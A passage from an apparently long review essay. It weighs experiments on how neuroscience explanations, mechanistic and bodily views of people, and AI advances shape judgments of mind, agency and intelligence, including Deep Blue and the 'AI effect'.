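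The second experiment compared a brain image with an equally colourful map of brain activity that was harder to recognise as a brain. The third used a real BBC article about detecting lies with brain scans, and asked students whether they agreed that brain scans could do this. The effects in the three experiments were modest, at 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40 standard deviations, and the second (t = 1.85) was significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test. In the third experiment, the image made students agree more with the article's conclusion but not with its headline, "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals".

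Other writers went much further than McCabe and Castel. Michael and colleagues quote a claim from an education journal that brain images make teachers and scientists more likely to believe what they read, although McCabe and Castel had tested only undergraduates.

Michael and colleagues had hoped to build on the finding, but had trouble reproducing it. They then ran ten experiments with a total of 1,971 people, using the BBC article because it had produced the largest of the three effects. Only one experiment, with 68 participants, gave a significant result. In the largest, with 529, the image raised agreement by 0.04 points on a four-point scale. Combining all ten with the original data gave an increase of 0.07 points (95% interval 0.00 to 0.14), which would hardly matter even if it were real. The increase in the original experiment was 0.26 points.

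The articles in these experiments were already about brain research, so a picture may have added little. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues tested pictures with explanations that were otherwise purely psychological. Adding a sentence about the brain raised ratings by 0.88 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a brain image as well raised them by only another 0.05. Similarly, in courtroom experiments by Marshall and colleagues, a scan of a psychopath's brain didn't change his sentence.

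### Is it the brain or the extra words?

The original experiment with text had two flaws. Explanations that mentioned the brain were longer, and people tend to prefer longer explanations. The added words also broke up the circular sentence, which made the circularity harder to spot.

Fernandez-Duque and colleagues dealt with the second problem by putting the irrelevant information in a separate sentence after the explanation. They dealt with the first by comparing sentences about the brain with similar sentences from other fields. For an experiment on mentally rotating objects, for instance, students might read that certain lobes of the brain were active, that industrialisation affects how people perceive complex objects, or that a gene variant is correlated with performance. Across four experiments, 385 students took part. The table gives differences in average ratings on a seven-point scale.

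| Experiment | Brain sentence over none | Brain over social science | Brain over other hard science | Good explanation over circular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | – | – | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.31 | – | 0.80 |
| 3 | – | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| 4 | – | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, adding an irrelevant sentence about the brain raised ratings more than replacing a circular explanation with a good one did. Unlike in the 2008 study, it raised ratings about as much for good explanations as for circular ones. Students who did well on tests of logical reasoning were generally no less susceptible to the effect.

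Fernandez-Duque and colleagues suggest that information about the brain was more convincing than information from genetics, physics or mathematics because people regard the brain as the engine of the mind, so information about it seems to belong in any explanation of thought. Length can't explain the difference, and prestige can't easily explain it either, since students rated the other natural sciences highly too. The researchers' suggestion makes the preference look less foolish, because activity in the visual areas of the brain is more relevant to mental rotation than most facts about genes are, even if it doesn't explain the finding. They acknowledge that relevance could count as part of an explanation's quality.

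Weisberg and colleagues controlled for length differently. They wrote long and short versions of explanations with and without neuroscience, and found that length and neuroscience each raised satisfaction on its own. On a scale from −3 to 3, explanations that mentioned the brain averaged 0.34 and the others 0.11. That gap is about an eighth of the typical spread of individual ratings, and much smaller than the gap between good explanations, which averaged 0.58, and bad ones, which averaged −0.13.

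In the second study, people chose the more satisfying of two explanations, one good and one circular, or said the two were equal. They picked the good one in 63.5% of trials when neither mentioned the brain and in 72.0% when both did. When only the circular one mentioned the brain, they picked the good one in 51.7% of trials. The drop came mainly from undergraduates. Among people recruited online, the rate did not differ significantly between trials where only the circular explanation mentioned the brain and trials where neither did.

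Participants also gave reasons for their choices. One thought an explanation "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff". Another complained that naming the frontal lobes "just states where the processing is occurring". In 84% of the reasons that mentioned the brain, participants counted it in the explanation's favour.

Technical vocabulary doesn't seem to cause the effect. In a third study, people found explanations that mentioned "brain scans" just as satisfying as ones that mentioned "fMRI scans" and the parietal lobe.

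### More satisfying, but hardly more persuasive

A meta-analysis of 60 experiments from 28 publications estimated the average effect of neuroscience text and images at 0.25 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of 0.18 to 0.31. Excluding eight outliers lowered the estimate to 0.20. There were also signs that small studies with null results had gone unpublished, so the true average may be even lower.

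The average combines two kinds of ratings that neuroscience affected differently. In experiments where each person saw only one kind of material, neuroscience raised ratings of satisfaction, quality and understanding by 0.28 standard deviations, but agreement with the material's claims by only 0.09. The meta-analysts noticed this difference after they had seen the data. It might also partly reflect the difference between text and pictures, because 11 of the 18 experiments on agreement were the BBC-article experiments with brain images. But the other seven also found very small effects, between −0.08 and 0.12.

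People can feel that they understand something better when they don't. In one experiment in the meta-analysis, neuroscience raised readers' ratings of their own understanding by 0.94 standard deviations, but it didn't make them better at finding a flaw in the study they had read about or more convinced by that study.

The effect was also larger when the same people rated explanations with and without neuroscience (0.28) than when different people rated each kind (0.18). Newspaper readers rarely see a version without the neuroscience for comparison, so the smaller figure is probably a better estimate of the effect on ordinary readers.

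### Lizards and testosterone

People might prefer any explanation that refers to something more basic, not just explanations that mention the brain. To test this, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor arranged six fields in a hierarchy in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, with social science at the top, then psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics. They gave 259 people explanations of findings from every field. Half the participants read explanations that stayed within the field of the finding. The other half read ones that included irrelevant information from the next field down or, for physics, about smaller particles or more fundamental forces.

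One finding was that male anole lizards, which bob their heads to attract females, bob faster when another male is nearby. The good explanation was that they are defending their territory against a rival. The reductive version added that aggression is associated with elevated testosterone. The researchers matched the explanations for length.

On a scale from −3 to 3, the reductive explanations averaged 1.26 and the others 1.04. People rated the reductive explanations higher in five of the six fields, which suggests that the appeal extends beyond information about the brain. However, the difference was clearly significant only for psychology, where the added information was about the brain, and marginal for the other four. In social science, people rated explanations that included psychology lower than those that did not (0.90 against 1.13). Hopkins and colleagues take the results for psychology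 and social science to mean that people are generally reluctant to accept explanations at the level of the person.

This account is compatible with the weaker appeal of genes and mathematics in Fernandez-Duque and colleagues' experiments. The brain is the next level down from psychology, whereas genes are several steps away from a mental task such as rotating an object in the mind.

Later tests have not supported the broader claim. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, failed to find the effect in three preregistered online experiments, some of which used the original materials. They suggest that the effect may be weaker than researchers thought and may be changing over time. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure* lists another failed attempt, from a student replication project (p = 0.376).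 It is less informative because it also failed to show clearly that people prefer good explanations to bad ones (p = 0.062), one of the most reliable results in these experiments.

There is little evidence that the effect of neuroscience has changed over time. Across the 60 experiments in the meta-analysis, it shrank by only about 0.01 standard deviations a year, which could easily be due to chance. It is still plausible that people prefer lower-level detail in general, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that text about the brain makes psychological explanations more satisfying.

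Expertise seems to protect people from this effect only within their own subject. *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019) tested 580 people with graduate training in philosophy or one of six sciences. Irrelevant detail still swayed scientists when the explanation came from outside their field.

### Does a satisfied reader deny intention?

None of these experiments asked people both how satisfying an explanation was and whether someone had acted on purpose. Most of the findings to be explained were about things people don't do on purpose, such as overestimating what others know, so there was no intention for readers to deny.

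Fernandez-Duque and colleagues came closest to measuring both how convincing people find irrelevant neuroscience and how much agency they attribute to others. In three of their experiments, students also answered questions about free will, determinism and whether the mind is separate from the brain. Their answers did not correlate with how much the irrelevant neuroscience had raised their ratings of the explanations. However, each experiment had only about 100 participants, so it would have missed a correlation of 0.2 about half the time. The questions also measured general beliefs, and a person's general belief in free will poorly predicts how they judge a particular agent.

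Fernandez-Duque and colleagues also mention a 2013 experiment in which a brain image made people more willing to accept deterministic explanations of crime and less inclined to condemn it. This result concerns blame rather than intention, and because brain images have had so little effect in other studies, it would need to be replicated before anyone relied on it.

The content of the explanations is another reason for caution. In the lizard story, the reductive version mentioned testosterone as well as the purpose of defending territory, so readers who preferred it were preferring a purpose and a mechanism together. Readers can like an explanation better when it includes a mechanism and still think the purpose is just as real. The neural version of the Erta story, by contrast, leaves out thoughts and desires altogether.

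The effect could even increase attributions of agency. McCabe and Castel cite the idea of "neuro-realism", that the public regards a phenomenon as more real once brain imaging has apparently shown it. Suppose people read that a man threw a punch because he wanted revenge, and that brain areas involved in emotion were active at the time. If the detail about the brain makes the explanation more satisfying, they may become more confident that he wanted revenge.

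An experiment could test this by describing an act whose purpose is uncertain, explaining it in terms of the person's mental states, and adding an irrelevant sentence about the brain for half the readers. All readers would rate how satisfying the explanation was and how likely it was that the person acted on purpose. The added sentence would give readers no reason to change their judgment of intention if the brain activity it described didn't produce the act and was equally likely whether or not the act was intended.

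## Do people see less mind in those they regard as machines or bodies?

A mechanistic explanation usually concerns one act or one finding, but people can also take a mechanical view of a whole person. A surgeon may think of a patient as a set of organs, and a manager may think of workers as parts of a production line. Psychologists study such attitudes as forms of dehumanisation, the tendency to see others as less than fully human. Mechanistic explanations might affect judgments of a person's mind in similar ways. In experiments, regarding someone as a machine or a body does not lower every such judgment, and people may credit the person with less self-control but more feeling.

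### Animals and machines

*Dehumanization* (Haslam, 2006) argues that people can deny someone's humanity in two ways because "human" has two meanings. One refers to traits that separate humans from animals, such as self-control, refinement, moral sense and complex thought. The other refers to traits that seem central to human nature, even if other species share them, such as emotion, warmth, curiosity and a will of one's own. When Haslam and his collaborators asked people to rate personality traits on both meanings, the two sets of ratings were either unrelated or negatively correlated.

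Haslam uses the term "mechanistic dehumanisation" for denying that people have emotion, warmth and a will of their own, which likens them to machines. Denying that they have self-control and refinement likens them to animals instead.

| | Likening people to animals | Likening people to machines |
|---|---|---|
| What it denies them | Self-control, refinement, moral sense, complex thought | Emotion, warmth, curiosity, individual will |
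| Usual feeling towards them | Disgust or contempt | Indifference |
| How it explains their behaviour | By their desires | By causes, with little mention of reasons |
| Typical settings | Ethnic conflict, disability | Medicine, technology |

Neither attitude requires hatred. In an association task, Loughnan and Haslam found that people linked artists more with animals, and businesspeople more with machines.

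Mechanistic dehumanisation overlaps with mechanistic explanation in the table's third row. Haslam cites research by Bertram Malle showing that people mention background causes more often, and reasons less often, when they explain other people's behaviour than when they explain their own. A man might say that he shouted because a colleague had insulted him, but that the colleague shouted because of a difficult childhood. Haslam suggests that this is a subtle, everyday form of dehumanisation. However, people know their own reasons better than anyone else's, so they may cite background causes for others' behaviour only because they don't know the reasons.

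Researchers mean different things by "agency". Haslam uses it for individual will, which he thinks people deny to those they liken to machines. Gray, Gray and Wegner use it for capacities such as self-control and planning. A cold, efficient executive who carries out company policy without question might have little agency in Haslam's sense but plenty in theirs. Both senses differ from acting on goals, which a dog does when it scratches at a door.

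### Bodies that feel more and plan less

Gray, Knobe and colleagues (2011), in *More Than a Body*, found that drawing attention to someone's body made them seem less capable of agency but more capable of experience. Feminist accounts of objectification, or treating a person as a thing, would lead us to expect a decrease in both. In Martha Nussbaum's influential account, objectification includes denying that a person can make choices and disregarding what they feel.

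In the first experiment, 159 people saw a photograph of a student, Erin or Aaron, that showed either the face alone or the face and upper body. They rated how capable the student was of self-control, planning and acting morally, and of feeling pleasure and desire. A later experiment used matched portraits of ten adult film actors, clothed or naked, and another used pictures of one actress. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means as capable as the average person.

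| Picture | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Student, face only | 3.23 | 3.38 |
| Student, face and upper body | 2.90 | 3.65 |
| Film actors, clothed | 3.26 | 3.18 |
| Film actors, naked | 2.92 | 3.28 |
| One actress, clothed | 2.92 | 2.91 |
| The same actress in a sexual pose | 2.58 | 3.45 |

People must be judging at least two things when they attribute mind, because ratings of agency fell while ratings of experience rose. If both ratings rose with a single overall amount of mind, they would have moved in the same direction. Researchers who measured only competence and intelligence would have found the fall in agency and might have concluded that people saw less mind in general.

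Gray and colleagues call this a redistribution of mind, but the gains and losses don't always balance. Among the film actors, nakedness lowered ratings of agency by 0.34 points and raised ratings of experience by only 0.10, so the average of the two fell. The measure of experience was also weak in the first experiment. Ratings of hunger were almost unrelated to ratings of pleasure and desire, so the researchers dropped them. That left only pleasure and desire, the feelings that a picture of bare skin is most likely to bring to mind. In the portrait experiment, 527 usable participants rated six feelings, including pain and fear, and the increase in experience was much smaller. The evidence that a focus on the body lowers perceived agency is therefore stronger than the evidence that it raises perceived experience.

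Two further experiments tested whether these judgments affect how people treat others. In one, 83 people read about two men. Michael has double-jointed wrists, type A blood and a pulse of about 80. Jeffrey remembers names by linking them to other words, and finds his way by making a mental map. Participants thought Jeffrey would deserve somewhat more blame if both men left a restaurant without paying, and that Michael would suffer more if a mugger attacked them both.

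This experiment comes closer than any other in the paper to describing a person mechanistically, but Michael's blood type doesn't explain why he left without paying. Readers also learned that Jeffrey plans ahead, but not whether Michael does, so they may have been responding to the evidence of Jeffrey's planning instead of to the description of Michael's body.

In the last experiment, participants chose tasks for a man in another room, knowing that one of the tasks involved uncomfortable electric shocks. Those who had seen a photograph of him without a shirt chose the shocks an average of 8.0 times out of a possible 40, compared with 13.7 times for those who had seen him clothed. The shocks were not real, and the analysis included only 35 people. Still, the result is the opposite of what we would expect if seeing someone as a body meant disregarding their pain.

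Other researchers have found that focusing on the body lowers both kinds of judgment. The review *Seeing Eye to Body* concludes that when people focus on a woman's physical qualities, they perceive her as being like an object without a mind. Gray and colleagues acknowledge several studies with similar results and suggest that hostility may explain the difference. In-Mind's *Look in my eyes. I said in my eyes!* describes one of these studies, by Mina Cikara and colleagues. Men who scored higher on hostile sexism attributed less agency to sexualised women and showed less activity in brain networks that help people think about minds.

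Hostility is a plausible explanation, but the study by Cikara and colleagues is weak evidence for it. They measured the men's hostility but didn't manipulate it, so something else about these men could account for the link. Their result for agency also agrees with Gray and colleagues' result. The two results differ on experience, but lower activity in a broad brain network doesn't show that the men thought the women felt less.

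### Biological explanations of mental disorder

The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz complained in 1973 that psychiatric classification turns patients into "defective machine[s]". Haslam cites this as an example of mechanistic dehumanisation. He suggests that this form of dehumanisation is closely linked to a lack of empathy, since people who see someone as emotionally shallow will find little in that person to empathise with.

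In *Effects of Biological Explanations for Mental Disorders on Clinicians' Empathy*, Lebowitz and Ahn (2014) had American clinicians read about patients whose symptoms had either a biological or a psychosocial explanation. The clinicians felt less empathy for patients when the explanation was biological, even though a biological cause can make patients seem less responsible for their condition and so more deserving of sympathy.

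*The "Side Effects" of Medicalization* (Kvaale, Haslam and Gottdiener, 2013) combined the results of experiments on "biogenetic" explanations, which attribute mental disorders to causes such as genes or brain chemistry. These explanations made people blame those affected less, but also made them more pessimistic about recovery and more likely to see those affected as dangerous. All three effects were small, roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, and the increase in perceived danger may partly reflect journals' preference for positive results.

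Pessimism and fear could both come from believing that biological causes are permanent, a belief that also seems to affect how dangerous people think an offender is. If so, explaining that a disorder is both biological and treatable should reduce the pessimism and fear.

These findings do not show that biological explanations lower attributions of agency. In this research, people mostly blame someone for having a disorder, and they can do that without thinking that the person intended to become depressed, for example. Less empathy also doesn't imply that clinicians attribute less experience to patients, because a clinician may believe that a patient is in great distress and still feel little in response.

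Bare skin and biological explanations both draw attention to the body, but bare skin led people to give fewer shocks, while biological explanations led clinicians to feel less empathy. This may be because skin suggests a creature that feels pain, while a chemical imbalance suggests a faulty part. If so, neural explanations should have effects more like those of chemical-imbalance explanations, because most people are no more familiar with neurons than with engine parts.

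### Enemies with plans

Some of the worst dehumanising language comes from people who attribute considerable agency to their victims. Over (2021), in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*, points out that Nazi propagandists compared Jews to rats and lice but also accused them of cunning, malice and scheming. In a single 1939 work, Hermann Esser called Jews parasites and worms, but also swindlers and deceivers. Calling someone a traitor or a swindler, unlike calling them a rat, makes sense only if they have intentions.

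Over argues that attributing such intentions to people can put them at greater risk. People who seem to be scheming look both threatening and morally responsible for the threat, so violence against them can look like justice. She cites experiments by Tage Rai and colleagues in which thinking about a potential victim's mental states increased violence that people saw as morally justified.

Over also criticises how Haslam decided which traits count as human. His participants considered what distinguishes humans from other species and what belongs to human nature. She suggests that they might have listed greed, jealousy and spite if they had compared humans with angels. People attribute such traits more to outsiders than to members of their own group, so outsiders would look more human on that list.

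Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, reply that Over misrepresents the research. They say that dehumanisation is a matter of degree, so someone can seem less human than others and still have some human traits. They also defend leaving out traits such as spite, arguing that researchers who included them could no longer distinguish dehumanisation from dislike. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, agree that she mostly challenges an exaggerated version of the theory, but think her suggestions raise questions the field needs to answer.

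The defenders may be right about how to define dehumanisation, but their reply doesn't help measure attributions of agency. A person who accuses an enemy of plotting has attributed a goal to him, even if an unpleasant one. A low score on a list of mostly attractive human traits is therefore weak evidence about whether people think someone acts on intentions.

Later experiments have supported both sides. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* reports the result stated in its title, which favours Over. Vaes, Dapor and colleagues (2026), in *A Process Account of Dehumanization*, concede that Over exposed "an important weakness" in measures based on lists of traits. But they report that when researchers asked participants both how typical each trait was of a group and how human the trait was, participants still saw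 outsiders as less human, beyond what prejudice against them would explain.

Vaes, Dapor and colleagues also describe four experiments that recorded brain activity instead of using lists of traits. Participants saw a series of human faces, occasionally interrupted by doll-like ones. An unexpected image normally produces a burst of brain activity roughly 300 milliseconds after it appears. In nearly all the experiments, this burst was smaller when the human faces belonged to another group, which the researchers interpret as a weaker distinction between those people and mindless objects. The size of the effect correlated with an indirect measure of how much mind participants attributed to the faces. But the recordings can't show which mental states a viewer attributes. Someone could distinguish less sharply between a foreigner's face and a doll's and still believe the foreigner is planning harm.

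### Seeing people as language models

People can now compare themselves with a new kind of machine, the chatbot. In *LLMorphism*, published in May 2026, Capraro gives that name to the biased belief that human minds work like large language models. The paper makes an argument but presents no data, and Capraro acknowledges that there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is or what effects it has.

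Capraro suggests two ways the belief could spread. People may notice that a chatbot writes as they do and conclude that they think as it does. Terms such as "training data" and "next-token prediction" may also become everyday ways of talking about thought, as terms from mechanics and computing did. But Capraro argues that two systems can produce similar sentences by very different processes. He accepts that people do predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned, and objects only to treating these partial similarities as a complete account of the human mind.

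Capraro expects a "thinning" of agency. If people describe a colleague's broken promise as output generated from earlier inputs, they may stop asking what the colleague intended or whether an apology is due. He worries that mechanistic explanations will crowd out questions about reasons, much as a fire engineer asking about a missing safety feature may treat the lightning as background, although he doesn't think such explanations are incompatible with responsibility. His concern presupposes that a language model has little agency. Someone who thought that language models pursue goals could compare a colleague to one without denying that the colleague has goals.

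Unlike most dehumanisation, LLMorphism need not involve contempt, and people can apply it to themselves. But experiments suggest that AI can also make people see others in general as more machine-like. *AI-induced dehumanization* includes an experiment in which 127 Americans read one of two versions of an article about AI. One version ended with the prospect of devices that give better emotional support than the people around us, and the other with a warning that AIs "will never actually feel these emotions". Participants then rated how much mind AI has and how human they considered people in general.

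Participants who read about emotionally supportive devices attributed more mind to AI, especially the capacity to feel. They also saw people as more machine-like (3.30 vs. 2.52, d = 0.68), but not significantly more animal-like. The paper's explanation is that when AI seems closer to humans, people lower their view of humans towards their view of AI.

Participants next read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose between an Amazon and a Costco gift card for a prize draw. About 93% of those who had read about supportive devices chose Amazon, compared with 74% of those who had read a warning that AI feels nothing. In a preliminary test, 40 people read about the warehouses but not about AI, and 80% of them chose Amazon. The gap may therefore be partly due to the warning making people more considerate, and not only to the other article making them less so.

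A larger experiment, with 844 people, found a smaller effect. Participants saw a furniture website and said how many of 5,000 bonus points they would give to charity if they won them. When the site had an AI designer, they offered an average of 1,318 points with a humanlike mascot and a conversational style, and 1,716 without them (d = 0.23). When the site had no AI, the mascot made no significant difference.

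In these experiments, people saw less humanity in others after seeing more mind in a machine. No participants read a mechanistic explanation of human behaviour, so the experiments don't test Capraro's claim that such explanations reduce the agency we attribute to people. The result for machine-likeness may also reflect judgments of emotion and warmth more than of whether people act on goals.

The effect also depended on how capable the AI seemed. In another experiment in the series, an AI with more humanlike emotional abilities made people seem more machine-like when its capabilities were moderate (3.27 against 2.85). When its capabilities were extreme, people seemed less machine-like, though not significantly (2.78 against 3.02), and significantly less animal-like (3.12 against 3.56). Perhaps people no longer see an AI that far exceeds human abilities as comparable to them, and instead notice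 how they differ from it.

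## Why do machine abilities seem less intelligent once they are understood?

When a machine does something that seemed to require intelligence, people often decide that the task didn't require it. Computer scientists call this reaction the AI effect. People who react this way usually point to how the machine works, much as readers of the Erta story could point to chemical reactions. They may fail to recognise intelligence because they can see its mechanism, or they may have correctly learned that the task needs less intelligence than they had thought.

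### Origins of the AI effect

In a 1948 report, Alan Turing wrote that when we can explain and predict a thing's behaviour, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". He also proposed a test in which a judge plays chess against a person and against a "paper machine", someone who follows a program by hand. The judge has to tell them apart by their play, without seeing how either chooses its moves. In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing said that when a machine acquires an ability usually reserved for humans, people call its method "really rather base" and deny that it is thinking.

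In 1961 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested that "intelligence" refers to whatever performances "we happen to respect, but do not understand". He compared it to depth in mathematics, since a theorem can seem trivial once one really understands its proof. Looking inside a program is similarly disappointing, because the high-level routines only pass control to other routines, and the low-level ones consist of loops and trivial operations. Minsky warned against concluding that computers can't think, because the human mind might seem just as unmysterious if we ever understood its structure.

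The best-known version of the idea comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) gives it as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", but Tesler writes in *CV*, a page on his website, that he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet" around 1970. He explains that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so if a machine or an animal can do something, they conclude that it doesn't require intelligence.

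The historian Pamela McCorduck described an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb AI's practical successes, leaving AI researchers with the unsolved problems. For example, reading printed text and recognising speech were once central problems in AI but later became ordinary engineering.

Minsky, Tesler and McCorduck make different claims. If Minsky is right, a machine should stop seeming intelligent when people understand how it works, whereas Tesler's view implies that this should happen as soon as the machine succeeds, even if people don't understand how it works. People can likewise dismiss an animal's cleverness without knowing anything about its brain. McCorduck's paradox can occur without anyone changing their mind about intelligence. For example, engineers may stop calling speech recognition "AI" simply because it has become a standard product.

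### Deep Blue's pawn sacrifice

Chess is a useful case because Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, described the same move before and after he learned how a computer had chosen it. In February 1996 he began a match against Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM. In the first game, which Kasparov lost, the computer pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily capture it. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he calls this "a wonderful and extremely human move". The move damaged his pawn structure and opened up the board, but he could see no forced way for the computer to win the pawn back. A human player might have made the move on instinct, but Kasparov had thought that a computer never would, and he felt that he was facing a new kind of intelligence.

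Kasparov later learned that Deep Blue had calculated the play as far as the recovery of the pawn, six moves later, so in that sense it hadn't sacrificed anything. He then wondered whether a move is "intelligent" if a machine makes it for completely different reasons from a person's. He won the match, and concluded that he had seen some signs of intelligence, but of "a weird kind, an inefficient, inflexible kind".

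In 1997 Kasparov lost to an improved version of Deep Blue. In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, he asked whether artificial intelligence has to copy human thinking or should be judged by the end result. Years later, in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, he was much more dismissive. He wrote that Deep Blue had won by brute force, evaluating 200 million positions a second, and was intelligent only "the way your programmable alarm clock is intelligent".

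Kasparov's opinion of the machine clearly fell, but we can't attribute the whole change to his learning how it worked. Before his first verdict, he had also played five more games against it and seen it play without a plan whenever it had no concrete goal to calculate towards. By the time he compared it to an alarm clock, he had lost to it, which may have given him a reason to belittle it.

Part of the change was also sound reasoning. A player who gives up a pawn without knowing how to recover it shows a feel for the position. But a player who has calculated the recovery could make the same move without that feel, so learning of the calculation should make the feel seem less likely. A commentary in Time explained away Deep Blue's apparent courage in a similar way. The computer left to capture a pawn while Kasparov was attacking, and returned just in time to win. We would call that composure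 in a human, but Deep Blue had already calculated that capturing the pawn was safe.

Neither discovery gave Kasparov a reason to stop treating Deep Blue as a player with aims. He beat it in 1996 by working out what he called its "priorities", such as winning material or attacking the king, and steering the game towards positions where it could pursue none of them. Kasparov thought this might have been his biggest advantage, because the computer couldn't do the same to him. He thought it less intelligent than he had before, but he still predicted its moves from its goals, as Dennett had recommended 25 years earlier.

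### Did people overlook intelligence or learn about chess?

Before Deep Blue, some people expected that a program would need general intelligence to beat the best chess players. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written between Deep Blue's two matches against Kasparov, Davis quotes one such prediction from Hofstadter's book. Hofstadter speculated that programs that could beat anyone at chess would be "programs of general intelligence", and might turn down a game because they would rather talk about poetry.

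Deep Blue could only produce the next move in a chess game. Davis points out that it couldn't answer the question "What is checkmate?" or say whether a bishop now on a black square would ever stand on a white one.

Someone who shared Hofstadter's expectation therefore had good reason to revise it. Suppose an observer thinks that one advanced program in a hundred has general intelligence. The observer also thinks that half the programs with general intelligence could play championship chess, but only one in a thousand of those without it. Learning that a program plays at that level then makes general intelligence likely:

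P(general intelligence given championship chess) = (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.83.

Now suppose the observer concludes from Deep Blue that, given fast enough hardware, half the programs without general intelligence could also play championship chess. Playing at that level no longer distinguishes one kind of program from the other, and the probability falls back to 0.01. The numbers are invented, but they show how learning something about chess can rationally cause a large drop, without any change in the observer's standard for intelligence.

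This kind of learning should affect people's judgments differently from a bias against visible mechanisms. If people have learned that chess doesn't require general intelligence, they should be equally unimpressed by a chess program whose workings are secret. They should be more impressed if the program can also explain checkmate and discuss poetry, even if they know exactly how it works. If they are instead biased against visible mechanisms, the secret program should still impress them, and new abilities should make little difference once those are explained too.

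The history of chess mostly favours the learning explanation. Hofstadter had predicted what else a champion-level chess program would be able to do, and Deep Blue couldn't do it. Davis had thought the prediction far-fetched even in 1979, so he didn't have to lower his opinion of chess when it failed. He still thought Hofstadter had a deeper point, because Kasparov won in 1996 by stepping back from the game to find the machine's weaknesses. Davis added that this point would stand even if a later program could beat a human who did so. He was claiming that a machine capable of abstraction could do far more than one without it. The next chess result had little bearing on that claim, even if a critic of AI might accuse him of moving the goalposts in advance.

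Minsky's example from mathematics is better evidence that understanding can mislead. A proof that took great ingenuity to find may seem trivial to a student who has just understood it, but the student would be wrong to infer from its simple steps that finding it took no intelligence. Minsky noted that people may still wonder how anyone discovered the proof. People could make the same mistake about a machine if they confuse how easily they can follow an explanation of what it did with how hard it was to do.

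### Reading about advances in AI

The nearest experiments test something closer to Tesler's explanation. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin published five studies in 2023, with 5,111 participants. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they listed 20 human attributes. AI seemed to share ten of them, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a personality, being moral and feeling love. In a survey, 200 people rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but the gap was much smaller for the shared attributes.

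About 800 other people then read an article about the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. Santoro and Monin call this the "AI Effect", although it differs from what Minsky and Tesler described. They found it again when they only told people that AI was improving.

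They had also expected people who read about AI to rate the shared attributes as less essential, but this did not happen. Participants rated logic as just as central to being human, even if machines were better at it. This counts against the idea that people discount an ability as soon as a machine acquires it. However, participants might have answered differently if asked whether using logic takes intelligence, rather than how much it matters to being human.

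The distinctive attributes included holding beliefs and having desires, which people ascribe to a system when they take the intentional stance. Participants in the initial survey therefore thought AI much less capable of these than humans are. But the later question was about human nature, so the answers don't show that reading about AI changed anyone's view of whether it has beliefs or desires. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin note that AI increasingly shares the distinctive attributes. They ask whether people will get used to this or keep finding new ways to tell humans and machines apart.

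*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that seems to conflict with Santoro and Monin's. Its three experiments, with 920 people, tested whether the agency people see in robots, which covers capacities such as planning, communication and thought, affects how important they think agency is to humanity. In the first experiment, 80 people read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency. Another 80 read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner still had very little, and 80 read nothing. All then rated seven capacities on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans).

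| Text about robots | Perceived agency of robots (1 to 7) | Importance of agency, robots (1) to humans (7) |
|---|---|---|
| High agency | 5.18 | 4.65 |
| No text | 4.41 | 5.01 |
| Low agency | 3.06 | 5.20 |

People who read about highly capable robots gave lower ratings of importance than people who read nothing (d = 0.46). Xu and colleagues attribute this to "distinctiveness threat", the feeling that the boundary between one's own group and another is disappearing. In the second experiment, with 350 people, those who read about capable robots agreed more strongly with statements such as the claim that robots blur the line between humans and machines (5.10 against 4.09 out of 7). This feeling statistically accounted for the lower ratings of agency. In the third experiment, they manipulated the threat directly, and the results again supported their explanation.

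The scale is ambiguous, however. Someone who has just read that robots are good at planning may move towards the robot end because planning now seems essential to robots, without thinking it less essential to humans. When Santoro and Monin asked only about humans, they found no drop in how essential people thought such abilities were. Even after reading about highly capable robots, people on average placed agency slightly on the human side of the midpoint.

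Neither team varied how well people understood a mechanism. Participants read that machines had become more or less capable, and the researchers tested whether human identity could explain the results. Their findings suggest that news of a machine's success may change people's attitudes by itself, which would make the effect of understanding hard to isolate. After Deep Blue's victory, for example, the public learned both that it had won and how. An experiment on understanding would have to tell all participants about the same success and explain the mechanism to only some of them.

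### The mill, the nation and the room

Philosophers have long asked readers to look for a mind inside imaginary machines. Leibniz had readers picture a human body enlarged until they could walk into it, as into a mill. They would find only "parts pushing one another" and nothing to explain a perception. He concluded that perception must belong to a simple substance and not to a machine.

In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the citizens of China coordinating their actions to carry out together the same functions as the program of a mind. He was challenging functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does and not by what it is made of. Functionalism seems to imply that the nation as a whole would be conscious, but most readers feel that it wouldn't be. Block argued that this intuition justifies rejecting functionalism, at least tentatively, if there is no good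 argument for the theory and no reason to disregard the intuition.

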